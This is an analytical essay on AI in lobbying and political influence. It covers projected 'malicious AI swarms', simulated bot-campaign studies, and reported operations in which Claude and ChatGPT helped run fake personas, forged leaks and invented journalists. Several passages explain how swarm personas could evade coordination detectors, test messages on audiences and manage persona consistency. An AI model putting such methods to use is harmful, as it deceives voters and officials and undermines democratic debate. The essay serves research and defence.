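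They propose that lobbyists publish, within a few days of a meeting, a short summary of what they asked for and why they think it serves the public. This would be especially effective against microlegislation, which depends on concealing who benefits. A reporter could compare the requests with later amendments, and an LLM could do this for thousands of meetings. A lobbyist could still describe a request vaguely or give a misleading reason, but the statement would be on record.

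Sanders and Schneier also want shorter bills on single subjects and more time between an amendment and the vote, because disclosure can work only if there is time to act on it. Congress often packs unrelated matters into enormous bills that it has to pass by a deadline, so members have little power to object to one paragraph. Their February 2023 follow-up, published by Harvard's Belfer Center, adds limits on campaign contributions, which would make it less useful to know exactly whom to pay.

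AI advice also exposes a gap in the rules on who must register as a lobbyist. The federal Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 covers people who are paid to contact officials themselves and whose lobbying takes up at least a fifth of the time they spend working for a client. A company that sells software telling executives whom to call and what to say may not contact any officials itself. Nay asked how the law should change as AI takes over more of the work, but did not settle on an answer. If clients had to report what they ask of officials, whoever planned the request, regulators would not need to decide whether the software is a lobbyist.

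### Who gains from cheap strategy

Nonprofits and ordinary citizens have been least able to pay for this work, so Nay hoped that lower costs would help them more than well-funded organisations. Sanders and Schneier expected the opposite. Who benefits more depends on which costs fall.

Suppose, with invented figures, that researching and drafting one provision costs $60,000, and that a lobbying campaign raises the provision's chance of becoming law by 10 percentage points. A newcomer must spend another $40,000 to get meetings. A large company already employs lobbyists, so adding a subject to their meetings costs only $5,000 more. Lobbying is worthwhile when a tenth of the provision's value exceeds the total cost.

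| | Minimum value now | Minimum value if research and drafting are free |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | $1,000,000 | $400,000 |
| Large company | $650,000 | $50,000 |

The large company and the newcomer can both now pursue smaller provisions, so Nay is right that newcomers gain something. But the minimum value that makes a provision worth lobbying on falls by 92% for the large company and by 60% for the newcomer. The large company could afford to lobby on many minor provisions that no newcomer would find worthwhile, and few people would be watching those provisions.

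The gains may be more equal when a group needs information more than influence. A small charity that learns of a harmful bill in time can tell its members, testify at a public hearing or alert a reporter without a lobbyist. Among professionals, those who mainly sell research and drafting have the most to lose. Sanders and Schneier expected former members of Congress, the best-paid lobbyists, to be largely unaffected because clients pay for their connections.

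## AI swarms and the advantage of speed

Sanders and Schneier expected an AI lobbyist to beat its human rivals partly by acting sooner and in more places at once. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) applied similar reasoning to social media in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*. The article appeared in *Science* in January and has 22 authors, including David Rand, a senior author of both 2025 persuasion trials, and Maria Ressa, who runs the Philippine news site Rappler. It is a policy article based on other research, with no new experiment.

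### What makes a swarm

Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm by five properties. Its agents have lasting identities and memories. They coordinate towards shared goals while varying their tone and content, and they adapt in real time to engagement, platform signals and people's replies. They need little human supervision, and they can work across platforms. By this definition, a thousand accounts that repost one centrally written slogan are not a swarm. Neither were the Zurich accounts on ChangeMyView, which worked mostly independently of each other and had every comment checked by people.

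The article names five abilities that would set swarms apart from older networks of fake accounts. One operator could direct thousands of personas that respond to local conditions and periodically synchronise with a central program. The agents could map social networks to find receptive communities and win followers there. They could imitate people well enough to get past detectors that look for suspiciously similar activity. They could improve their messages by testing them on real users. And they could work around the clock for months or years, becoming familiar members of the communities they target.

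Most of the account of AI swarms is projection, and the article calls its paths to harm "conditional claims". It documents more modest developments, none of them a swarm. LLMs write falsehoods that readers rate as more human-like than those written by people, and they have changed firmly held beliefs in laboratory studies. Deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) appeared in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. A pro-Kremlin network called Pravda copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that programs collecting LLM training text will pick them up.

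The article uses the Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign as its baseline. In that campaign, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute part of this to the cost and slowness of human operators, which AI could overcome. But the agency already had hundreds of employees, and its problem seems to have been reaching people outside a small group. Faster writing would not solve that, although better mapping of social networks might.

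Later in 2026, Schroeder and a different group of co-authors returned to the evidence in a paper on Africa. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. They describe four levels of automation:

1. People use AI to write, translate or vary their messages.
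2. People direct a set of AI personas with distinct identities.
3. Agents change their messages and targets in response to feedback, with less supervision.
4. Agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals and divide the work among themselves.

They expect campaigns that combine people and AI to come before autonomous ones, because people supply local knowledge, working accounts and credibility. The fourth level is speculative.

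### Four paths to harm

The Max Planck Society's *AI "swarms" could quietly threaten democracy* warns mainly about invented consensus. A swarm could plant the same view in many unconnected communities, so that people who rarely agree on anything would seem to agree on it. According to the article, this apparent agreement could shift beliefs even when people dispute the individual claims.

Some human evidence supports the mechanism. In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026), 127 people discussed questions in a group chat with three AI agents. On factual questions, people changed their opinions fastest and furthest when all three agents disagreed with them throughout. The number of dissenters mattered much less on questions of value, such as policy preferences, which are closer to what people vote on. Some participants found the agents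 repetitive or scripted, concluded that they were acting together, and became more attached to their original view. The experiment lasted about half an hour, so it cannot show how people would respond to apparent neighbours they had known online for a year.

Dominating a platform also doesn't guarantee winning a vote. In 2025, Taiwanese campaigners tried to recall 31 legislators and a mayor. Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026), in *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, note that the recall campaign dominated the social network Threads but lost at the ballot box.

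Their own experiment tested whether online comments could sway an AI model. They asked three LLMs whether each official should be recalled, and gave them official evidence along with ten real comments from Threads, eight of them in favour of recall. The comments moved the models' average position 0.17 towards recall on a scale from −1 to +1, erasing nearly all of their initial lean against it. Showing fifty or a hundred comments had no greater effect, but choosing more extreme comments roughly doubled it. When one model passed its judgement to a second and the second to a third, more than half of the shift disappeared. The results matter to government offices that use AI to summarise the public's views, but an attacker could write ten such comments without a swarm.

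The second harm is the loss of independent judgement. The average of many people's guesses is often more accurate than an expert's, provided that their errors are independent. If every pair of guesses has a correlation of ρ, then N of them are worth only

N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With 100 people and a correlation of 0.2, that is 100 ÷ 20.8, or about five. A hundred personas with one operator are worth one, however varied their wording. A reader who takes them for a hundred separate people will give their shared opinion far too much weight, and may then repeat it to others.

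Thousands of personas could harass a journalist or an election official and adapt their abuse to the target's replies. The target might leave public life before a platform's staff found that the attack was coordinated. Harassment avoids most of the obstacles to mass persuasion because it does not need to persuade anyone and has to reach only one person, who is probably easy to contact. Of the four harms, harassment would gain the most direct advantage from volume and speed.

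The last is distrust. People who believe that much of what they read comes from machines may retreat to private groups, or listen only to celebrities and verified accounts. Others may dismiss a genuine critic as a bot. Schroeder and colleagues think that some attackers would welcome exposure, because news of a manipulation campaign also spreads doubt. They add that platforms have a reason to limit the damage, since they lose money when users leave, though perhaps only enough to keep people engaged.

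### How many tests an audience allows

An A/B test shows two versions of a message to similar groups and keeps the one that gets the better response. Schroeder and colleagues write that, "with sufficient signals", swarms may run "millions of micro-A/B tests" and spread the winning versions at machine speed. Schroeder left out the condition when he told the University of British Columbia, in *Swarms of coordinated AI bots can flood online communities and threaten democracy* (2026), that swarms "probe audiences with many variants, measure responses, and amplify the winners".

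The condition matters a great deal. For a yes-or-no response such as a click, the web page *Binary outcome sample size calculator* uses a common rule of thumb for the number of views that each version needs:

n = 16 × p̄ × (1 − p̄) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two response rates and p̄ is their average. The rule gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. Telling a 2.0% response rate from 2.2% takes

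16 × 0.021 × 0.979 ÷ 0.002² ≈ 82,000 views per version

or about 164,000 for the pair. A million such tests would need some 164 billion views. A swarm whose posts attracted 10 million views a day, which would be a great success, would take 45 years to collect them. An LLM could write the two million posts in a tiny fraction of that time, so the audience sets the pace.

Larger differences are much easier to detect.

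| Response rates compared | Views per version | Views for a million tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% and 2.2% | 82,000 | 164 billion |
| 2.0% and 2.5% | 14,000 | 28 billion |
| 2.0% and 3.0% | 3,900 | 7.8 billion |
| 2.0% and 4.0% | 1,200 | 2.3 billion |

A propagandist can also accept more mistakes than a scientist. Showing each version to 10,000 people and keeping whichever does better would pick the 2.2% version about 84% of the time, with an eighth of the views. Adaptive testing saves more views by showing the leading version more often and dropping weak ones early.

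Pooling the data also helps, because if messages vary in ten ways, such as tone, length and opening, every view provides information about all ten. As long as each feature's effect doesn't depend on the others, 164,000 views can test ten features instead of one. A swarm could also train a model on past responses to discard weak messages before posting, as Hackenburg and colleagues did with chatbot replies.

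So a swarm could learn a lot from far fewer than a million tests. Even at the strict standard, 10 million views a day would allow about 60 tests a day, more than most human campaigns could plan. But the returns shrink quickly, because once the obvious improvements are made, the remaining versions differ less, and halving the difference quadruples the views needed to detect it.

A swarm's tests can also show how many people liked or shared a post, but not how many changed their minds. Measuring opinions requires a survey, for which *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation* (2024) gives the rule n = 16σ² ÷ θ², where n is the number of participants per message, σ is the standard deviation of their answers and θ is the difference to detect. If answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 30, detecting a one-point difference between two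 messages takes 14,400 participants for each. A swarm that relies on likes instead may become very good at provoking people without persuading them. Swarms also cannot assign users to versions at random, as an advertiser can, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees each post.

### Breaking news, revision and deadlines

Speed can mean responding to the news, revising a message or acting before a deadline. A swarm that is good at one of these may gain nothing from the others.

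Answering quickly helps most when news has just broken. On 14 December 2025, a terrorist attack at Bondi Beach in Sydney killed 15 civilians. Open Forum's *Capturing the narrative* (2026) describes the AI-generated falsehoods that followed, including a manipulated video of the state's premier and a fake photograph that portrayed a human rights lawyer as an actor wearing stage blood. In those first hours, people searching for news find little reliable information, a gap known as a data void, and even chatbots may repeat a fresh falsehood. A week later, the same images would have had to compete with far more information. However, one person with an image generator could have made each of them, so the example is better evidence for the value of speed than for the value of swarms.

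An early lead may not last until a decision is made, because persuasion fades, as it did in the American election trial. A false story could still do lasting damage if someone acted on it the same day, for instance by attacking a person it named.

Revising a message quickly helps when a campaign gets many responses soon after sending it, as it can on a large platform. Campaigns get very few responses from legislatures. An 11-member committee votes once on an amendment, so a campaign can't use the votes to test different versions of its message. When Southern California's air regulator amended its heater rules, an LLM could have rewritten the opposing emails in minutes, but the campaign would still have had to find residents willing to send them.

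Acting before a deadline is the closest of the three to what Sanders and Schneier had in mind. Being faster changes the result only if

time AI needs < time available < time people need

If a committee publishes an amendment at nine in the evening and votes at nine the next morning, a firm with AI agents might analyse it and write to every member overnight, while a citizens' group that needs three days would miss the vote. If the vote were two weeks later, both would be in time and the firm's speed would give it no advantage. Public comment periods usually last weeks, and a comment filed on the first day has no more legal weight than one filed on the last. Officials then take months to read all the comments, whoever wrote them.

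A lobbying team that works in many states has less time for each bill. If it needs three working days to deal with a bill in one state, it would need 150, or about seven months, to cover all fifty, and many legislatures adjourn sooner than that. This is the best argument for a speed advantage in lobbying, and it doesn't depend on secret personas. Legislatures could remove much of the advantage within each state by allowing more time between an amendment and the vote, as Sanders and Schneier recommend for other reasons. Extra time is not an option when a rumour starts the night before an election, because nobody can postpone the election to answer it.

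### Simulated campaigns

Researchers cannot ethically release a swarm on real voters, so they have tested swarms on simulated ones. Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, put ten AI operators on a simulated network with 40 ordinary AI users and told the operators to promote a candidate and a hashtag. In one version the operators knew only their goal. In another they also knew who their teammates were, and in a third they met regularly to vote on tactics.

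The operators did almost as well when they only knew their teammates as when they also voted. Knowing their teammates raised the share of their reposts that went to one another's content from 82% to 96%, and the share was 94% when they also voted. Ordinary users also reposted them more often, an average of 0.75 times per post in the first version, 1.02 in the second and 1.19 in the third. But the operators' audience was no more varied, and the number of comments they received hardly changed. Each version ran only three times, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

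*On Capturing the Narrative* (Vassar, Masood and Pearce, 2026) describes a much bigger exercise, a student competition in which 108 teams from 18 Australian universities built bots to influence a fictional presidential election among 4,000 simulated voters. Half the teams worked for each candidate. Over four weeks their bots wrote 7,068,206 posts, about 60% of the platform's content and nearly 1,800 for every voter. The scoring rewarded engagement as well as changes of opinion. Most teams chose volume over subtlety, and one finalist told the organisers, "We needed to get a bit more toxic to get engagement."

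The left-leaning candidate narrowly won. When the organisers reran the election without the bots, the other candidate won, with a swing of 1.78%, and they concluded that the bots had changed the result. In UNSW's *Inside the cyber competition that trains students* (2025), Hammond Pearce, who led the competition, invited readers to imagine the effect of a year of such bot activity. A single rerun is weak evidence, though. If each of the 4,000 voters had chosen by tossing a coin, two elections would typically differ by about a point through chance alone. Several runs with and without the bots would show how much of the swing came from them.

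In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026), three of whom also worked on the *Science* article, created 10,000 simulated civilians, each with a personality and a place in a network of followers. In the active runs, 1,000 AI operators joined the platform. An AI manager tracked their progress and sent them private guidance through ten phases, from studying the population to evaluating the results. The researchers matched each active run with one that had the same civilians and rules but no operators or manager. They made 13 such pairs for each of two campaigns.

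Every civilian had opinion scores from 0 to 10. When a civilian encountered a post, an LLM judged it and a fixed formula set the change in the score:

change = persuasiveness × trust in the source × the civilian's openness to change × repetition × rate of change × direction × the judge's confidence

The repetition term shrinks each time a civilian sees the same post. With invented values of 0.5 for persuasiveness, 0.4 for trust, 0.1 for the rate and 0.8 for confidence, and 1 for openness and repetition, a hostile post would lower a score of 6 by 0.016. The researchers then measured the campaign's effect as

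(change in average score with operators) − (change in average score without them)

and reversed the sign when the aim was to lower the score.

One campaign promoted both trust in Russia and support for eating insects, and achieved shifts of 0.130 and 0.132, each equivalent to about 1.3 points on a 100-point scale. The other attacked trust in public institutions and achieved a shift of 0.336, or about 3.4 points. All three shifts are very unlikely to be due to chance. The campaign against institutions also drew much more discussion. By the end, 43% of the civilians' measured posts were on its subject, compared with 4% on the other campaign's two subjects combined. A further run with 100,000 civilians and 10,000 operators tested only whether the system could work at that size.

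Even these small effects required one operator for every ten civilians. At that ratio, a campaign in a country with 50 million adults would need five million personas. About half the civilians had some contact with an operator, a reach that few real campaigns achieve.

The shifts also follow from the formula. A relevant post either moves a civilian in its own direction or has no effect, so the simulation cannot reproduce the resistance that Lee and Lee saw in some participants. Olejnik and colleagues say that their results do not estimate real-world persuasion. They also did not test speed, because they compared an active campaign with no campaign. Their system would be well suited to comparing two campaigns that differ only in whether they can revise their guidance.

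### Whether simulated citizens behave like people

Other research gives good reason to doubt simulated citizens. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had LLMs play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate or betray the other. They described the same personality in prose, in bullet points or in a table. Changing the format shifted one model's cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points. The change with the largest effect on that model shifted another model's rate by only one point, so researchers cannot assume that a result from one model holds for another. Two members of the team had worked with Orlando on the hashtag simulation.

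Simulated survey answers have similar problems. *Simulating Tenant Responses to Energy Policy Interventions with Transaction-Cost-Aware LLM Agent* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Bisbee and colleagues, who found that the answers can match broad averages but vary too little and change with the wording of the prompt. A simulated population with too few eccentric or stubborn people may be easier to persuade as a group than a real one. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) describes a "validation crisis", in which many studies check only whether the simulated behaviour looks plausible.

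This uncertainty limits attackers as well as researchers. If simulated citizens reacted as people do, a swarm could test a million messages on them overnight without showing any to a real person. At present, it would risk choosing the messages that work best on a particular LLM rather than on people.

### Languages and internet access

Swarms would work better in some places than others. In their paper on Africa, Schroeder and colleagues point out that LLMs perform much worse in many African languages than in English. Local people can more easily recognise a persona that makes factual or cultural mistakes. But the shortage of data in these languages also weakens platforms' moderation software, which may flag innocent posts or miss coded insults and coordinated stories. Attackers can hire local people to correct the text, or write in a regional or colonial language instead, so the weakness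 may harm defenders more than attackers.

Limited internet access also restricts a swarm's direct reach. About 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region were online in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide, and radio remained the most widely used source of news. But a large share of the journalists, officials and politicians who shape national debate are online. A radio presenter who mistakes a swarm's posts for public opinion could repeat its message to listeners who have never used social media, and an online correction might not reach them.

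### Defences and their costs

Schroeder and colleagues do not expect any defence to stop swarms entirely. They want to make attacks more expensive and easier to discover, starting with software that continuously looks for accounts whose coordination is too close to be accidental. With this approach, nobody has to decide which political claims are true. In the hashtag simulation, pairs of operators reposted the same content about three times as often as pairs of ordinary users, which suggests that coordination can leave traces. But those operators were not told to hide, and real attackers could imitate the patterns of genuine movements.

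Genuine movements also coordinate, often in sudden bursts. Suppose a platform has 10 million accounts, of which 10,000 belong to swarms, and a detector catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It would flag 9,000 swarm accounts and 99,900 genuine ones, so 92% of the flagged accounts would be genuine. Judging groups of accounts together should reduce the error, but a mistake could then silence an entire protest campaign. Platforms should investigate flagged accounts rather than remove them automatically.

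The article's user-side labels, which it calls "AI shields", do less damage when they are wrong, though they can still discredit a real person without removing anything. They would mark posts that probably came from a swarm and let each user hide them or move them down the feed. If the scoring ran on the user's own device, the platform would learn nothing new about what that person reads. Shared feedback could warn other users, but a swarm could corrupt it by approving its own posts and reporting its opponents.

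Proof of personhood would require each account to show that it belongs to a real person. This would make large swarms harder to run, because thousands of personas would need thousands of people. However, many people have no identity documents, biometric checks create sensitive records, criminals can hijack verified accounts, and dissidents and whistleblowers need anonymity. Schroeder and colleagues therefore suggest cryptographic methods that confirm a user is human without revealing who it is, with occasional repeat checks. They also propose a symbolic subscription fee, which seems less useful. At a dollar a month per account, 10,000 personas would cost $10,000 a month. A government could easily afford that, but the fee would be a barrier for some of its poorest critics.

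None of these checks stops a real person from posting what an AI system wrote. The paper on Africa predicts that influencers, activists and ordinary supporters will pass on AI-written messages under their own names. Like the one-click letters that officials receive, these messages come from real people but give a false impression of spontaneous agreement.

Any defence that a government controls is open to political abuse. Schroeder and colleagues note that domestic politicians are among the biggest sources of misleading information, so the people who would write the rules may benefit from the manipulation. A ruling party could use a detection mandate to punish a hostile platform. Schroeder and colleagues think the most dangerous option may be official AI agents that answer manipulation with labelled counter-messages. They would allow these agents only after someone has verified a manipulative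 campaign, and only with independent oversight and published criteria.

Their proposed AI Influence Observatory would have less power and so be harder to abuse. Universities, civil society groups and international bodies would share evidence in a common format and publish verified reports of incidents, but would not impose penalties themselves. The observatory would depend on platforms for data, and a careful investigation might finish long after an election. It would also need strict privacy rules, because evidence of coordination includes records of who talks to whom. But it could establish whether autonomous swarms are operating, which governments should know before they require millions of people to prove they are human.

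## Influence operations that used commercial AI models

AI swarms are still a projection, but people have used commercial LLMs in real influence operations for several years. The companies that sell the models have published most of the evidence. Their reports describe the operators' work in some detail but can rarely show whether it changed anyone's opinion, and the best evidence on that question still comes from a campaign that people ran by hand.

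### Russia's Twitter campaign in 2016

*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency Foreign Influence Campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) compared Americans' exposure to the agency's posts with changes in their opinions. The polling company YouGov surveyed the same people in April 2016, in October and shortly after the election. In the last survey, they said whether they had voted and for whom. They had also agreed to share their Twitter account information, according to *Exposure to Russian Twitter campaigns in 2016 presidential race* (2023), a New York University summary.

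One percent of users received 70% of the exposure to the agency's posts. On average, each of them had about 230 times as many of these posts in their feed as each of the other users. *Exposure to Russian Twitter Campaigns in 2016 Presidential Race Highly Concentrated*, from the Center for Social Media and Politics, reports that highly partisan Republicans were more likely to be in the exposed group. Most of that group probably didn't need persuading to vote against Hillary Clinton.

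The study found no measurable effect on opinions or voting, but it covered only Twitter, and the agency also used Facebook and Instagram. The study was not an experiment, and it could have missed a very small effect, which might matter in a close election. The campaign may also have done harm in other ways, for example by making Americans doubt the election result.

### An influence service run through Claude

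In April 2025 Anthropic reported that it had banned a customer who sold influence as a service, running more than 100 accounts on Facebook and X for clients in several countries (*Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude*, 2025). The clients' messages supported or attacked European, Iranian, Kenyan and Emirati interests, according to Candid.Technology's *Anthropic’s Claude AI exploited to for hundreds of fake political personas*. Anthropic thought the messages resembled those of state-backed campaigns but could not confirm that a state was behind them.

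Claude helped to create a persona with consistent political views for each account. When a real user posted something, Claude judged whether the persona should like, share, comment on or ignore the post, given the client's aims. It wrote any comments in the appropriate language. It also wrote prompts for image generators and evaluated the pictures. According to Software Plaza's *Claude AI exploited in global influence campaign using 100+ fake political personas*, a structured file recorded each persona's activity and changing political stance to keep the persona consistent over time.

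People still found the clients, set the political objectives and built the system that connected Claude to the accounts. But they let Claude decide which posts to ignore, a decision that the Internet Research Agency's staff made themselves. This takes some judgement, because an account that comments on everything looks like a bot. It is a small part of the strategy that Sanders and Schneier had in mind, and a mistake such as a badly chosen "like" does the operator almost no harm.

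The 100 personas engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts, and none of their content went viral. "Engaged with" is vague and could include users who never noticed that a persona had liked their post. If the total was 30,000, each persona engaged with about 300 accounts on average. Anthropic said the operator preferred long-term engagement and moderate political views to viral posts. That approach is probably harder to detect. It also makes the lack of viral posts a poor measure of failure, and nobody surveyed the users the personas engaged with.

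### The GoLaxy documents

GoLaxy, a Chinese company with roots in the Chinese Academy of Sciences, appears to have had more ambitious plans for targeting. In August 2025, Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University described 399 pages of its internal documents in the New York Times essay *The Era of A.I. Propaganda Has Arrived, and America Must Act*. The documents outline a system that would collect people's social media posts, profile each person's views and weaknesses, and generate messages tailored to that profile. Personas would deliver the messages and adapt to the replies.

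The evidence that GoLaxy carried out these plans is much thinner. The documents refer to work in Hong Kong around the time of the 2020 national security law, and in Taiwan before the election of January 2024. But they are the company's own account of its services, and companies that want government contracts have good reason to exaggerate. GoLaxy denied running a network of bots or profiling people psychologically. The documents do not show how many people in either place received a message or changed their minds because of one.

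The documents show that GoLaxy collected data on American public figures, but they don't show that it ran a campaign in the United States. It had gathered information on at least 117 members of Congress, about a fifth of the total, and on more than 2,000 other public figures. These profiles are only a first step toward the map of political influence that Sanders and Schneier predicted. There is no public evidence that GoLaxy could estimate what would change a particular member's vote, or that it sent tailored messages to any of the 117.

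### Dark Clark and the Social Research Center

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, is the most detailed recent account of AI in influence operations. It covers two campaigns that used fronts, which are organisations or identities that hide who controls them.

OpenAI named the first campaign Dark Clark. Its operators worked from Russia. They mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, but also tried to influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. They appear to have controlled a body called the Social Research Center, which claimed to study relations between India and Latin America. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) reports that they used the false name Mia Clark to hire researchers, pay their salaries and direct their work.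 OpenAI found more than 60 articles from the centre. Many contained original research by employees who apparently did not know they worked for Russians.

The operators mainly used ChatGPT for office work, such as translating and editing documents and writing reports to an unknown superior. In most cases OpenAI did not see them use its models to create campaign material. The exceptions included forged leaks and scripts for audio recordings. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that some of these circulated online, and that some of the operation's false claims spread far enough to draw fact-checks and official denials.

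In Dark Clark's most successful trick, the operators said they had emailed schools while posing as a regional education authority in Lima, and told them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a wartime Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. A Polish news site then picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban for people who profess support for Bandera, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

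The hoax worked because the schools trusted an official-looking sender and because Poles and Ukrainians already disagreed bitterly about Bandera. An LLM could have improved the Spanish, but a fluent forger could have done the same in 1996. The operators' own reports are unreliable, since OpenAI found that they took credit for events they had not caused, though OpenAI confirmed the press coverage and the politician's response.

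Dark Clark may share origins with the 2016 campaign. OpenAI found signs of a link between the operation and Politology, a network that grew out of the organisations of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the Russian businessman behind the Internet Research Agency. OpenAI could not establish that Politology ran the operation.

### Seven invented journalists

In the second campaign, which OpenAI named Bogus Bylines, Iranian operators invented seven journalists who wrote about the conflict between the United States and Iran. The operators used ChatGPT to polish the journalists' long English articles and to draft emails offering the articles to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 articles published or republished under the seven names in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets. It said the campaign looked like the work of a firm for hire, but it could not identify one.

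The earliest article appeared in July 2025 and the latest in October 2026, so the operation averaged roughly one every five days. One hardworking freelancer could write that much, so the AI seems to have improved the English more than it increased the output. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that a few years earlier, an Iranian operation would have struggled much more to produce English good enough for legitimate outlets.

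Some of those outlets did not check carefully what they published. Staff at Daily Kos, an American political site, had no chance to check, because one persona posted in its community section, where posts appear without prior review. Middle East Monitor, a British site, published at least 21 articles by four of the false authors and later removed their author pages. One of the outlets had nearly two million Facebook followers, but follower counts do not show how many people read the articles.

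The same operators also used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which attracted few likes, views or replies. They used the same AI for the articles, but an editor who accepts an article gives it an audience and some credibility, while a comment from an unknown account competes with millions of others.

When OpenAI published its first results on influence operations in 2024, its principal investigator, Ben Nimmo, said that AI could produce content but could not put it in front of people in a credible way (Michigan Public, 2024). OpenAI has now exposed 30 covert operations, and those that got material into real media outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

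In August 2026 OpenAI exposed Russian accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel that published an index of national "sovereignty" favorable to Russia. In a sample of 36 articles that the institute's website attributed to experts, 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. One, on migration, was attributed to an Australian food scientist. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), ChatGPT wrote promotional social media posts and comments, but not the website's articles. Typical posts got few views, though related Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. The institute later disputed press coverage of the findings.

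### Using AI to plan campaigns

American officials now believe that foreign governments also use LLMs for planning. *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) cites independent researchers and people familiar with US intelligence who say that operators have used tools such as ChatGPT and Claude to plan large propaganda campaigns abroad. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, said the tools could help foreign actors identify audiences and interfere more effectively. He called this "a significant evolution in the threat".

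That would support the strategic half of the 2023 argument, but it is hard to know how strongly. The intelligence sources spoke anonymously about analysis that is not public, and it was unclear whether anyone was using these methods against the midterms. "Planning" could mean anything from asking a chatbot for a list of hashtags to letting an agent run the campaign. Even a detailed plan from an LLM may be no better than what an experienced propagandist would have written in an afternoon.

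One test suggests that people were still doing much of the work in influence operations earlier in 2026. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, then a new model, two simulated influence campaigns and scored it against 70 criteria in each. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a copy of part of Anthropic's documentation, reports that the model was more capable than previous models but needed substantial human direction for most operational steps. It could not effectively manage a network of personas or coordinate content delivery by itself. The fully trained model refused almost everything, so the findings about its abilities presumably come from a version without safety training.

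Newer models are probably better at this. Bret Schafer of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies disinformation, told Drozdiak that AI agents already make it easy to run a whole campaign, from reconnaissance to distribution. OpenAI and Anthropic have not yet published a case of a whole campaign run with AI agents.

### How investigators grade impact

Investigators usually grade these operations on the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo devised in 2020, before he joined OpenAI. It has six categories, based on how far an operation's material spreads beyond its own accounts.

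| Category | What happened | Example from OpenAI's reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Activity on one platform, with no breakout | False posts on X about compromised ChatGPT user data |
| 2 | Several platforms without breakout, or breakout on one | The Iranian comments |
| 3 | Several platforms, with some breakout to real audiences | The International Burke Institute |
| 4 | Pickup by established media | The Iranian articles |
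| 5 | Amplification by prominent people | Dark Clark |
| 6 | A policy response, other concrete action or a call for violence | None so far |

The scale is practical because investigators can apply it within days using public evidence. It also discourages the common mistake of assuming that a large number of fake accounts had a large effect. But the categories describe where a story spread, not how many people believed it. Dark Clark reached Category 5, OpenAI's highest rating to date, because one politician responded to the Bandera story. A video with five million sympathetic viewers could get a lower rating if none of them were famous.

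The grade also applies to the whole operation, including everything people did without AI. Dark Clark's rating is therefore not a score for ChatGPT, which was used mostly to write the office reports.

Ratings can also look too high in hindsight. In October 2024, OpenAI put an operation that used the name Newstop Africa in Category 3, largely because of its apparent "information partnerships". The following August, OpenAI found that the operation's main X account had 172 followers. Its 50 YouTube videos had averaged about 5,100 views, with no sign that anyone had reshared them or cited them in the media. In another case, OpenAI graded the public side of an operation but had too little evidence to grade its covert side, such as attempts to deceive people directly.

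Views are not always real either. *How Russia uses AI to meddle in midterm elections* (Gordon, 2026) cites a Bloomberg investigation that found signs of inflated view counts on fake videos from a Russian operation. The scale also predates chatbots that answer questions about the news, and it has no obvious place for a false story that chatbots repeat. *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* (Council on Foreign Relations) describes a case in which Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated a false story from a fake video about a Texas Senate candidate.

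A survey like the one in 2016 would measure effects on opinion much better. But it would have to begin before the operation, and the researchers would need to know afterwards which respondents had seen which content. Nobody has published such a study for any of the AI-assisted operations.

### What the bans miss

OpenAI and Anthropic banned the accounts in these cases, but the operators can open new accounts or switch to another company's model. Both the Russian and Iranian groups had already used VPNs, which disguise a user's location, to reach ChatGPT. Publicly exposing an operation may damage it more than a ban does, because a fake journalist's name is hard to reuse once editors have seen it in the press.

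The published record is biased towards operations that companies can see. OpenAI can examine activity on its own models, but its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) acknowledges that operators may use different AI models at different stages. A campaign that used ChatGPT for its reports and a rival model for its propaganda would look to OpenAI as if it hardly used AI for propaganda. Dark Clark may be such a campaign. In July 2026 investigators found invoices showing that Politology had paid for both ChatGPT and Claude in the Central African Republic, but the investigators did not connect those accounts to Dark Clark.

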